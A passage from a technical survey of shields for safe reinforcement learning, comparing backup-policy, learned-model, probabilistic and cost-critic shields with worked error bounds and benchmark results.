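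Finding a good barrier function by hand is difficult for a complicated robot, and the barrier condition also requires an accurate dynamics model. If the dynamics are nonlinear, planning several steps ahead turns the quadratic program into a much slower problem. *Koopman-Based Linear MPC for Safe Control using Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) avoids this slowdown with a Koopman model, which adds features to the state until both the motion and the barrier are approximately linear. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha, 2026) learns such a model from data. On Safety Gymnasium's high-dimensional locomotion tasks, its filter reduced violations only in some settings. The paper attributes these mixed results to the filter's one-step speed barriers and linear model.

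### Checking that a backup policy can still recover

A backup-policy shield needs a backup policy and an invariant set, but no barrier function. Once the system is in the invariant set, it stays there as long as the backup policy is in control. For the car, the backup policy is full braking and the invariant set consists of the states in which the car has stopped short of the wall. Before executing the agent's action, the shield simulates that action followed by up to $N$ steps of the backup policy. It accepts the action if every simulated state is safe and the simulation ends in the invariant set. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

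If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second, it travels 11 m and reaches 12 m/s, and needs another 14.4 m to stop. The shield therefore accepts the action at any distance above 25.4 m. At 30 m it lets the car accelerate, while the barrier filter allowed only coasting. At 24 m the barrier filter braked gently, but the shield brakes fully because backup-policy shields do not compute the closest safe action.

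If the predictions are exact, safety follows by induction, because whenever the shield rejects an action, the backup plan it checked one step earlier is still available. This argument does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so developers only have to verify the backup policy, which can be much simpler than the agent's neural network.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, prove a rule of this kind for a train that must stop before a given point on the track. The shield decides whether the train may accelerate by using a formula, without simulation. In one version, the strength of the brakes is uncertain, and the formula uses a lower bound on it that rises as the train measures its own acceleration. If the train's brakes were guaranteed to provide only 3 m/s², the shield would have to allow 16.7 m for stopping from 10 m/s. If measurements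 raised the bound to 4.5 m/s², it would need to allow only 11.1 m. The bound is statistically valid if acceleration depends on the command in the assumed way and the measurement noise has the assumed distribution.

### How model error grows over the horizon

If developers don't know the dynamics well enough to write such a formula, a shield can learn a model from data. Every prediction then contains some error, and the next prediction starts from the wrong state. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in a one-step prediction and $L$ the factor by which an existing error can grow in one step. After $j$ steps the error is at most

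$$E_j=\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\cdots+L^{j-1}).$$

To be sure that the real system stays safe, the shield has to keep the predicted state at least $E_j$ away from danger. Suppose a robot must stay inside a corridor 2 m wide and $\varepsilon$ is 1 cm:

| $L$ | Margin after 10 steps | Margin after 50 steps | Usable width after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm | 1.80 m |
| 1 | 10 cm | 50 cm | 1.00 m |
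| 1.1 | 15.9 cm | 1,164 cm | none |

With $L = 1.1$, the margins on the two sides meet at step 26. From then on, no plan passes the check, even if the robot is in the middle of the corridor.

For a vehicle, errors in speed also become errors in position. Suppose the model of the car can be wrong by 5 cm in position and 5 cm/s in speed at each 0.1-second step. Stopping from 10 m/s takes 20 steps, over which the position error can reach about 2 m. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 40 steps, and the error can reach 5.9 m, so doubling the speed about triples the required safety margin.

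These errors accumulate only within a prediction, because the shield restarts from the measured state at every step. A backup policy that corrects deviations can also bring $L$ below 1. A shorter horizon needs a smaller margin, but it makes a backup-policy shield reject more actions, because the backup policy has less time to reach the invariant set. If a shield only checks whether the next few states are safe, shortening the horizon makes it miss dangers further ahead.

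### Gaussian-process models

Goodall and Belardinelli learn the dynamics with Gaussian processes, whose predictions are less certain where data are scarce. Their shield starts from the current state and, for each of the next $N$ steps, calculates a region that should contain the true state with high probability. It accepts the agent's action if all the regions are safe and the last one lies in the invariant set.

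The alternative is to simulate many random trajectories. But the shield would need about 46,000 trajectories, all of them safe, to show with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000, and it would have to repeat this at every step. In a test with a 100-step horizon, the direct calculation took 6.5 seconds, while just 5,000 samples took 116 seconds.

The overall guarantee adds up the risks of the individual steps. At 1 in 10,000 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90%. The proof assumes that:

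- the developer supplies a valid backup policy and invariant set
- the dynamics are smooth enough for the Gaussian processes to give reliable uncertainties
- the predicted states approximately follow a normal distribution.

Tests of the third assumption, with 5,000 samples per step, rejected a normal distribution at every step from 12 to 20 on the obstacle-avoidance tasks. The measured skewness was small, but a risk of 1 in 10,000 depends on the extreme tail, where small departures from normality matter most. The regions are also sized correctly only for a single straight boundary at a single step, so the real risk can be higher than the nominal risk when there are several boundaries and many steps.

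Goodall and Belardinelli compared their Gaussian-process shield with CPO, a Lagrangian version of PPO, and two versions of model predictive shielding, an earlier method that uses a backup policy. The table shows results for four of the ten tasks, averaged over five runs. "Safe" is the probability of safety at the end of training, which was 100% for the Gaussian-process shield and for Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding (DMPS), the newer of the two versions.

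| Task | Gaussian-process shield: return | DMPS: return | CPO: return | Safe | Lagrangian PPO: return | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, with a target speed | 31 | 65 | 152 | 98% | 171 | 81% |
| Mountain car | 91 | 81 | −30 | 99.5% | 73 | 88% |
| Obstacle, harder position | 23 | 20 | 15 | 94% | 34 | 0% |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 98% | 624 | 0% |

The conditions were unequal because DMPS had the exact dynamics and no noise, while CPO and PPO had no backup policy. The agent with the Gaussian-process shield trained inside the learned model, and on the basic cart-pole task its policy reached the best possible return with less than a tenth of the environment steps that CPO and PPO needed. Some violations occurred early in training, before the model was well calibrated, so the guarantee does not cover all of training.

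The perfect score on Hopper is misleading because the shield intervened at every step, so the backup policy kept the robot upright and the learned policy had no influence. The invariant set was too small to allow hopping. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the quality of the backup policy and the size of this set largely determine how useful the shield is. They also note that Gaussian processes become computationally demanding with more than about 20 state variables.

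### A linear model with a measured worst case

Ambadkar and colleagues' method, RAMPS, is designed for larger systems. It fits one linear model, $z_{k+1} = Az_k + Bu_k + c$, to the whole state space, where $z$ is the state or a set of features learned from it and $u$ is the action. The error bound $\varepsilon$ is the largest one-step error on held-out data, meaning transitions that were not used to fit the model. For a boundary with direction $p$, the margin after $j$ steps is

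$$E_j=\varepsilon\sum_{l=0}^{j-1}\|p^\top A^l\|_1.$$

This is the same growth as before, with powers of the matrix $A$ in place of powers of $L$. At every step, RAMPS solves a quadratic program to find a sequence of actions that meets a barrier condition with these margins over several steps. It chooses the sequence whose first action is closest to the agent's and executes only that action. Looking several steps ahead lets it handle actions whose effects are delayed.

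The table shows total violations during training. SPICE is an earlier shield, given the same learned Koopman features here for a fairer comparison. The other three baselines are constrained optimisers.

| Task | Sauté RL | CUP | P3O | SPICE | RAMPS, linear regression | RAMPS, Koopman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 703 | 673 | 620 | 459 | 193 | 172 |
| Cheetah | 183 | 122 | 185 | 169 | 7 | 26 |
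| Ant | 1,221 | 1,883 | 1,481 | failed | 162 | 111 |

The better version of RAMPS had 72% to 94% fewer violations than the best constrained optimiser on each task, and Ambadkar and colleagues also report higher rewards. Plain linear regression did better than the Koopman model on Cheetah, so the more elaborate model was not essential. RAMPS still had more than 100 violations on two of the three tasks, though it would have had none if $\varepsilon$ had been a true bound and every quadratic program had had a solution.

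A new transition can have a larger error than any in the held-out data. With 10,000 held-out transitions, the next transition from the same distribution has a 1 in 10,001 chance of exceeding the largest held-out error. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the chance that at least one transition exceeds it can be as high as 10%.

### Hidden physical parameters

A model can also become wrong because the machine or its surroundings change. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) consider robots whose mass, friction and other properties vary between episodes without the agent being told. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of neural networks trained beforehand. During an episode, only the weights in this sum change, and a least-squares fit to recent transitions gives their values.

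The shield draws several candidate actions from the policy and scores each one by its predicted safety, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, minus a margin for prediction error. Conformal prediction, which Scarbro and colleagues used for uncertain perception, sets the margin from recent errors. For a failure rate of 2% and 99 past errors, the error bound is the 98th smallest error. If that bound is 10 cm, the shield subtracts 20 cm because the positions of both the robot and the obstacle may be wrong. The shield then picks at random from the highest-scoring safe candidates. If none is safe, it takes the highest-scoring one.

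If the bound fails at a rate of $\delta$, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. Even with $\bar\epsilon=0$, a $\delta$ of 2% allows 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, close to the customary Safety Gymnasium limit of 25. The shield also looks only one or two steps ahead, because errors accumulate over longer predictions. A fast robot may need more time than that to stop.

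Kwon and colleagues trained point and car robots on four Safety Gymnasium tasks for 2 million steps, with three seeds. They combined the shield with a training penalty on risky actions and compared the result with six methods, including CPO, CUP and Sauté RL. These methods received the true values of the hidden parameters, which the shielded agent had to infer. The combination still gave a better balance of reward and safety, including in tests with parameter values outside the training range and more obstacles. CPO and Sauté RL also kept costs low in those tests, but they earned less reward. The shield made episodes 5% to 45% slower to run.

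Training the prediction model took another million steps of data, which considerably increases the number of samples needed. Kwon and colleagues warn that the guarantee can create false confidence when these data cover extreme conditions poorly.

### Simulation in a learned latent model

An agent that sees only camera images may have no positions and speeds to put into a formula. A latent model compresses each image into a short internal description, the latent state, and learns to predict how this state changes. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a shield on the latent model of DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains its policy on trajectories the model simulates. RECREG also learns its backup policy, by minimising violations in these simulated trajectories.

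At each step, the shield simulates 512 trajectories that start with the agent's action and continue with the backup policy for 30 or 50 steps. If more than 1% of them contain a predicted violation, the backup policy acts instead.

RECREG's theory, which covers finite problems, shows that the error in the probabilities of whole trajectories grows at most in proportion to the horizon. To keep the error in the estimated risk within 1% over 30 steps, the model's next-state probabilities must be accurate to within 1% divided by 30, or about 0.03%. Nobody can check this for a neural network that predicts latent states, so applying the guarantee to such a network requires assuming that it is accurate enough.

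Sampling adds further error. If the true risk is 1%, an estimate from 512 trajectories has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. The formula in the proof would require about 106,000 trajectories to estimate the risk to within 1 percentage point with 99% confidence.

The experiments used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, and three Safety Gym tasks with camera images. In the version of Seaquest shown here, the submarine must not run out of oxygen, be hit or surface without a diver. The baselines were unconstrained DreamerV3, DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty, and AMBS, an earlier latent-model shield. "Viol." is the number of violations per 1,000 steps.

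| Task | DreamerV3: return | Viol. | Lagrangian: return | Viol. | AMBS: return | Viol. | RECREG: return | Viol. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 2,440 | 0.53 | 706 | 0.98 | 2,350 | 0.42 | 3,140 | 0.44 |
| Point Goal 1 | 22.2 | 56 | 19.1 | 11 | 16.7 | 3.8 | 17.3 | 5.0 |
| Point Goal 2 | 20.6 | 188 | 12.7 | 34 | 6.4 | 13 | 7.9 | 21 |
| Car Goal 1 | 17.4 | 84 | 11.2 | 44 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 3.7 |

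RECREG had the highest return on Seaquest, where the safety rules largely coincide with good play. On the Safety Gym tasks, RECREG and AMBS performed almost identically. Both had far fewer violations than unconstrained DreamerV3, but also much less reward. Even with RECREG, the robot on Point Goal 2 had about 21 violations per episode.

### When the policy moves beyond its data

For all the learned models, the error bound covers the states in the data, but the policy visits new states as it improves. Suppose the car's model was learned from driving at up to 10 m/s, and its predictions were never wrong by more than 5 cm. If the agent then discovers that driving at 20 m/s earns more reward, the errors at that speed could be much larger. Testing on held-out data would not reveal these errors, because those data come from the same slow driving.

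Training may even lead the agent towards the model's errors. When the model misclassifies actions, the shield blocks some safe ones and allows some dangerous ones. If the dangerous actions it allows earn more reward, the policy learns to choose them more often. A policy trained inside the model can exploit its errors directly.

Conformal prediction has a related weakness, because its failure rate is an average. Suppose the bound fails on 2% of steps and the robot spends 5% of its time near obstacles. If all the failures occur there, the bound fails on 40% of the steps near obstacles. The adaptive version that Kwon and colleagues use widens its margin only after large errors, when the robot has already made the risky move.

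RAMPS regularly refits its model and measures $\varepsilon$ again with new data, which helps only after the agent has visited the new states. A shield that uses a Gaussian process can react earlier, because the model's uncertainty grows with distance from the data and the shield switches to the backup policy before the agent gets far from the states it has visited. This works only if the dynamics are as smooth as the model assumes. If a car has often driven on a dry road, for example, the model would have low uncertainty about a patch of ice next to the road, but its predictions there would be wrong.

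## Shields built from learned transition probabilities and cost critics

A shield would help most at the start of training, when the agent acts almost at random, but that is also when there is the least data to build one from. In many finite problems, developers know what can happen but not how often. They may know, for example, that a delivery robot can slip on a wet floor, but not whether it slips once in ten trips or once in a thousand. Knowing what can happen is enough to build an absolute shield, but a shield that allows a limited risk also needs the probabilities.

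### How much data a model needs

According to Hoeffding's inequality, an observed frequency lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability with confidence $1-\delta$ if the number of samples is at least

$$n=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating one transition probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence therefore takes about 18,400 samples. A whole model takes far more, because the 5% chance of error has to cover every transition. With 1,000 states, four actions and three possible outcomes per action, there are 12,000 probabilities to estimate, and each estimate is allowed only about a 0.0004% chance of error. This takes 65,000 samples for each action in each state, or 260 million in total.

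An error of 0.01 may also be too large, because errors add up over an episode. Suppose the model's next-state probabilities are always within 0.001 of the true ones in total variation. If we run the model alongside the real environment, we can match their random outcomes so that they diverge with probability at most 0.001 at each step. Over 100 steps, they diverge with probability at most 0.1, so the calculated risk can be wrong by up to 0.1. A policy with a calculated risk of 5% might really have a risk of 15%. For an action with two outcomes, reducing the error to 0.001 takes 1.84 million samples by Hoeffding's inequality.

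Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events because it gives the same margin for every probability. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is much narrower near 0 and 1. If an accident never happens in 367 trials, the interval's upper limit for its probability is below 1% at 95% confidence. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) tested such statistical improvements together with ways to exploit the known structure of a model, and reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 100.

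### A shield for the worst case

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the risk-budget shield for known models to learned ones. They sample every action in every state and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition probability. The result is a set of possible models instead of a single one. The shield then assumes that an adversary picks the most harmful probabilities within the intervals. When the agent takes action $a$ with a risk budget of $q$, the budgets $\alpha(s')$ that it assigns to the next states must satisfy

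$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\alpha(s')\le q,$$

where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains all the next-state distributions that fit the intervals. If the agent chooses at random between several actions, the condition applies to their average.

Suppose an action has a true accident risk of 3%, the remaining budget is 5%, and nothing can go wrong afterwards. If the observed frequency happens to equal the true risk, the shield loosens as follows:

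| Samples | Accidents | 95% interval for the risk | Can the agent always take the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% | No |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.0% to 4.3% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 300 | 2.7% to 3.4% | Yes |

A shield that treats the observed frequency as the true risk would allow the action in all three cases, but it would also allow many actions that are too dangerous. If the true risk were 8%, there would be a 52% chance of seeing at most one accident in 20 samples, and this shield would then allow the action. The robust shield would block it, because the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is at least 17% after 20 samples, even with no accidents.

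By the soundness theorem, if the intervals contain all the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows keeps the real risk within the limit, both during and after training. At an overall confidence of 95%, at least one true probability falls outside its interval for at most 5% of datasets, and with one of those datasets the shield could be unsafe in every episode.

The optimality theorem guarantees that a shield using exact worst-case risks still allows the best return achievable by a policy that is safe in every model in the set. The theorem requires each history in the simplified safety model to correspond to only one history in the full environment. A Pac-Man safety model that omits the coins can meet this condition, because the player's past positions determine which coins are left.

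As data accumulate, the intervals shrink and the best return under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy in the real environment. A further theorem bounds the remaining loss, but the bound is loose. With a model error of 0.001, a discount factor of 0.99 and a policy that stays 10 percentage points below the risk limit even in the worst case, the bound allows about 80% of the largest possible loss, before counting the other error terms.

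### Experiments with 10 to 20,000 samples per action

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran experiments on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man with one ghost. The permitted risk ranged from 1% to 50%. For each action in each state, they took between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator. They compared the robust shield with one that used observed frequencies and one that used the true probabilities.

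The robust shield met the required safety level in every task. The frequency-based shield often earned high rewards but frequently violated the safety limit with small and moderate numbers of samples. With very few samples, the robust shield sometimes did not exist, because even the safest policy exceeded the permitted risk in the worst case. With more samples, the robust shield's reward approached that of the shield built from the true probabilities.

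Each policy was evaluated in only 15 episodes per run, with three random seeds, so the measurements alone could not confirm a 1% limit. The data requirements were also large. The Pac-Man safety model has 4,624 states, so sampling just one action 20,000 times in each state would take about 92 million samples.

In one variant, the shield was not given the set of possible transitions. No amount of data can prove that an unseen transition has zero probability, so this variant assumes a minimum probability for every real transition. If this minimum is 1%, 367 identical outcomes in a row are enough to conclude, again with 95% confidence, that an action has no other outcome. If it is 0.1%, about 3,700 are needed.

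### Updating the shield during training

The robust shield needs a simulator or existing data because sampling every action in every state means taking dangerous ones. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) had already tried to avoid needing either in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*. Their program learns a model alongside the policy and blocks actions similar to those that previously led to undesired events. It allows actions it has never seen so exploration can continue. This significantly reduced undesired events during training, but the agent still has to learn from its first accidents.

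*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to probabilistic shields. It assumes that the developer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The agent uses Q-learning and records every transition. After every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the probability intervals and computes a new shield. By default, the shield allows an action if its worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

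Early in training, this method guarantees almost nothing. The first shield is computed without any data, so nearly every action appears too risky and the fallback rule usually applies. The agent also makes 5% of its choices at random from all actions, including those the shield forbids, so about five choices in a 100-step episode bypass the shield.

The agent explores without the shield because a worst-case shield cannot distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one the agent has hardly tried. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the data that would show the second to be safe. When the experiments restricted exploration to allowed actions, the agent settled on the first acceptable route it found. On two of the five tasks, this kept it from finding better routes.

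The choice of intervals involves a similar compromise. Intervals from Hoeffding's inequality have a statistical guarantee, but they needed so much data that the shield sometimes kept relying on its fallback rule. The default method, linearly updating intervals, starts from an assumed range and moves its ends towards the observed frequency. These intervals become precise sooner, but Meggendorfer and colleagues note that they cannot have this kind of guarantee.

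Even Hoeffding intervals lose their guarantee if a program recomputes them without correcting for the repetition. Suppose it computes a new set of 95% intervals after each of ten updates. Each set has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, but the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports this mistake in most earlier work on verifying models learned from repeated sampling, and concludes that it invalidates the proofs. The adaptive shield's Hoeffding intervals have the same problem, because the formula divides the permitted error among transitions but not among updates.

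A simple remedy is to halve the permitted error probability at every update. The tenth set of intervals then needs about three times as many samples for the same precision, and the hundredth about 20 times as many. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to be valid at all sample sizes simultaneously. With these and a more direct way of estimating the final risk, their method needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best one. But it deliberately explores unsafe states, so it does not make data collection safe.

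### What the adaptive shield achieved

The adaptive shield was tested on five small tasks, with 100 runs for each setting. On most of them, it had about as many violations during training as a shield with the true probabilities. The largest improvements over an unshielded agent came on two tasks:

| Task | Unshielded: reward | Unsafe episodes | Adaptive shield: reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
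| Crossroads | 9.6 | 40% | 5.1 | 0% |
| Gravity | 30.4 | 99% | 8.3 | 4% |

In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. In Gravity, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The shield with the true probabilities earned 19.9 on Gravity. The adaptive shield took about the same risk but earned less than half as much, because its knowledge of the model was incomplete.

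Cautious probability estimates did not always lead to a safer policy. In an aircraft task, the agent first found an imperfect route and collected a lot of data about it. The route then looked safer than the unexplored alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it even though a better route may have existed. Shields that used optimistic estimates allowed more exploration in this task.

The results also depended on the shield's horizon and update interval. In Crossroads, a shield that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer allowed the dangerous road, and 40% of episodes were unsafe. At 100 steps, it blocked that road. Updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 reduced the reward on Gravity from 8.3 to −2.3 but raised it on another task from 57 to 79.

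### Shields from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from existing records, so there is no exploration to protect. But the records may contain little data about the actions the new policy would take. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from such records before training starts. They assume that the possible transitions and the unsafe states are known.

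The method computes Hoeffding intervals only once, which avoids the problem of repeated updates. It then allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent could still reach its goal safely with a high enough probability. Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with high confidence, every action allowed under a permitted failure risk of $\theta$ also meets this standard in the real environment. As with other threshold shields, $\theta$ does not limit the risk over a whole episode.

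The shield works with algorithms for safe policy improvement, which try to improve on the policy that collected the data. One of them keeps the old policy's behaviour wherever there are too few records to justify a change. This is safe only if the old policy was safe, so the shield first removes the old policy's unsafe actions and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones.

Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 experiments on each of four benchmarks. Shielding helped most when data were scarce. In a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the ten worst shielded runs had a better average than the full set of unshielded runs at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, the shielded agent almost never learned a policy with a negative expected reward. With little data, it often avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal.

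The guarantee probably does not cover the cases where the shield helped most, because it requires every state to have at least one action that meets the threshold. Frozen Lake has up to 768 transitions, so at the 90% overall confidence used, even 100 records of an action leave a margin of about 22 percentage points around each probability, which is more than the permitted risk of 20%. With small datasets, the shield must often have used a fallback rule like the adaptive shield's.

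### ProSh: a critic in place of a model

Learning a transition table is impossible when a robot has continuous states, so *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a learned cost critic instead. For each state and action, the critic $Q_b(s,a)$ estimates the lowest future cost still achievable after that action. The backup policy always takes the action with the lowest estimate.

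Like the risk-budget shield for known models, ProSh adds a budget $x$ to the state, here the expected cost that the agent may still incur. The agent proposes a probability $\pi(a)$ for each action and a budget $y_a$ for what follows. Each $y_a$ must be at least $Q_b(s,a)$, and the average budget must not exceed the current one:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,y_a\le x.$$

If the proposal exceeds the budget, the shield mixes it with the backup policy. The backup policy receives just enough probability, $\lambda$, to bring the average down to $x$:

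$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_a\pi(a)\,y_a-x}{\sum_a\pi(a)\,y_a-Q_b(s,a_b)},$$

where $a_b$ is the backup action. If even the backup action is too expensive for the budget, the shield uses only the backup policy.

The paper motivates this with a problem that has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, the other has no reward or cost, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. The best safe policy chooses each action with probability 0.5, which gives an expected reward of 0.5 and exactly meets the limit. An absolute shield would block the costly action and leave the agent with no reward. Sootla and colleagues' method, which limits the cost of each episode, would also reject that action.

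With ProSh, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. Suppose it proposes always taking the costly action. That action needs a budget of 1 and the backup action needs 0, so the formula gives $\lambda=(1-0.5)/(1-0)=0.5$ and the shield produces the fair coin flip. Half of all episodes then have a cost of 1, twice the limit. ProSh operates like a shield but guarantees a limit on the average cost, so it keeps the agent in the safe policy set, not the safe state set.

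The result depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic estimates the cost of the first action as 0.8 instead of 1, and the agent assigns that amount, $\lambda$ falls to 0.375. The agent then takes the first action 62.5% of the time, and its expected cost is 0.625.

### The critic's error

In the conference version, Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *ProSh*, prove that a shielded policy with an initial budget of $x_0$ has an expected discounted cost of at most

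$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c},$$

provided that $x_0$ is at least the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost. Here $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs and $\Delta_b$ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. The bound holds throughout training and, unlike CPO's, contains only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma_c)$. But at the experiments' value of $\gamma_c=0.995$, the extra term is still $400\,\Delta_b$. Keeping it below 1 requires a critic that is never wrong by more than 0.0025. If each step costs at most 1, an error of 0.5 already makes the bound useless, because the total discounted cost cannot exceed 200.

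It is hard to verify that a neural network critic has such a small error. Test episodes measure the cost of the current backup policy, but $\Delta_b$ compares the critic with the best possible backup policy, which is unknown. The maximum also includes states the agent has never visited. A critic can match every recorded episode and still be badly wrong in a rare, dangerous state. The critics that Gao and colleagues tested consistently underestimated cost, even on average.

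The full paper lists settings where the error should vanish, including exact tables with sufficient exploration and very large networks that stay close to their initial weights during training. These results apply in the limit of long training or large datasets, so they give little information about the error in the first episodes. ProSh can start with a budget below the real limit as a safety margin, but choosing the size of the margin also requires an estimate of $\Delta_b$.

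Exploration adds another term to the bound. If random noise replaces 1% of the agent's actions, the proof limits the additional discounted cost to at most 134. The implementation instead adds a small amount of noise to every action, so this calculation does not apply to it.

### Why optimality requires a deterministic environment

ProSh can recover the best safe return as the critic's error vanishes, but the proof covers only environments where each action has a single outcome. When an action has several possible outcomes, ProSh gives each next state a budget equal to its estimated minimum cost plus the same extra amount. In the earlier example with two equally likely corridors, the risk-budget shield could reserve its whole budget for the corridor with the shortcut, but ProSh has to split it evenly. Suppose the budget is 0.1, the shortcut has an expected cost of 0.2 and all other routes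 have no cost. Under ProSh, the agent can then take the shortcut only half the time it is available.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning where a larger budget would be most useful. The theorem for the robust shield allows any division of the budget, but the shield's experiments also used an even split for simplicity.

### ProSh on Safety Gymnasium

The experiments combined ProSh with TD3, an off-policy algorithm, and compared it on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with five methods: CPO, FOCOPS, two Lagrangian versions of TD3, and PPO-Sauté, which applies Sootla and colleagues' method to PPO. Each method trained for 1 million steps with three seeds.

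| Task | Cost limit | ProSh's cost during training | ProSh's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | Always under the limit | Higher than CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Sauté |
| Hopper | 10 | Always under the limit | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, lower than PPO-Sauté |
| Point Circle | 10 | Under the limit after a short time | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car Circle | 10 | Under the limit after a short time | Slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
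| Point Goal | 5 | Under the limit on average, with some violations | Lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car Goal | 5 | Under the limit on average, with some violations | Slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |

CPO and FOCOPS exceeded the limit on all six tasks. Besides ProSh, only PPO-Sauté was consistently safe, but it earned very little reward on the two Goal tasks. ProSh's advantage was therefore greatest on tasks where some reward was available without much risk.

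The short runs favoured off-policy methods. A million steps would allow only 50 CPO updates if each used as many steps as in Wagner and colleagues' experiments. ProSh also used different learning rates for different tasks, while the other methods kept OmniSafe's settings. The results are good evidence that ProSh can learn safely from relatively little experience, but weaker evidence that it would still do better after a full training run.

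## How a shield changes learning, alone and with a trust region

A shield also determines which data the agent learns from. This can speed up learning because fewer episodes end in an accident, or slow it down because the agent never reaches some useful states. When a shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm has to credit the result either to the action the agent proposed or to the one the shield executed.

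### When a shield saves samples

An agent that explores at random may crash long before it finds any reward. Suppose a goal is 40 steps away and each random step has a 5% chance of ending in a crash. Only $0.95^{40}\approx13\%$ of episodes last long enough to reach the goal. If a shield prevents the crashes, every episode lasts that long, so the agent gets almost eight times as many chances to find the reward.

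In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues tested shields on small grid tasks where the agent cannot observe the full state. On one task with obstacles, a random policy without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. The benefit depends on how hard exploration is. When the agent could observe the full state, it quickly learned the best policy even without a shield.

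A shield can also take over the hardest part of a task. In the first of two demonstrations in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone delivers a package while a second drone may try to collide with it. The shield treats the second drone as an opponent, so the agent only has to learn the route. Over five runs, the shielded agent never crashed and reached a reward similar to the unshielded agent's in a fraction of the time.

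Alshiekh and colleagues found faster learning on most of their tasks:

| Task | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in two grid worlds | Violations during training | No violations, usually faster learning |
| Car driving around a block | Still crashed at the end of training | No crashes, faster learning |
| Atari game Seaquest | No safety guarantee | Similar score, no violations |
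| Hot-water tank | Found the best policy | Found it much sooner |

In the grid worlds, some of the gain probably came from extra updates. When all three actions in its ranking were unsafe, the agent updated its estimates for those three and for the replacement action after a single step. In Seaquest, the safety rules covered only when the submarine should surface, so the shield removed little of the game's difficulty.

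### When a shield costs samples

The second drone demonstration has no opponent, but in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of displacing the drone. The threshold shields look 20 steps ahead and use thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

| Shield | Route learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest path | Relatively high risk of a crash |
| Threshold 0.03 or 0.05 | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | Fastest learning and highest reward |
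| Threshold 0 | All the way around a building | Safest, but lower final reward |

A shield with a threshold of zero blocks the useful route, so training cannot recover the lost reward. The two looser shields block only the riskiest routes, which narrows the search without removing the good solutions.

A shield can also make the data less varied. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task. If a shield always keeps a robot away from staircases, for example, the robot has to estimate the value of states near them without any data from those states.

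Preventing accidents does not lead the agent to the goal either. On a task where the agent must evade another robot, a random policy reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without Carr and colleagues' shield and in 8% with it. The shield improved learning only slightly, because it seldom blocked an action and the actions it blocked would rarely have caused a collision.

### Convergence with a fixed shield

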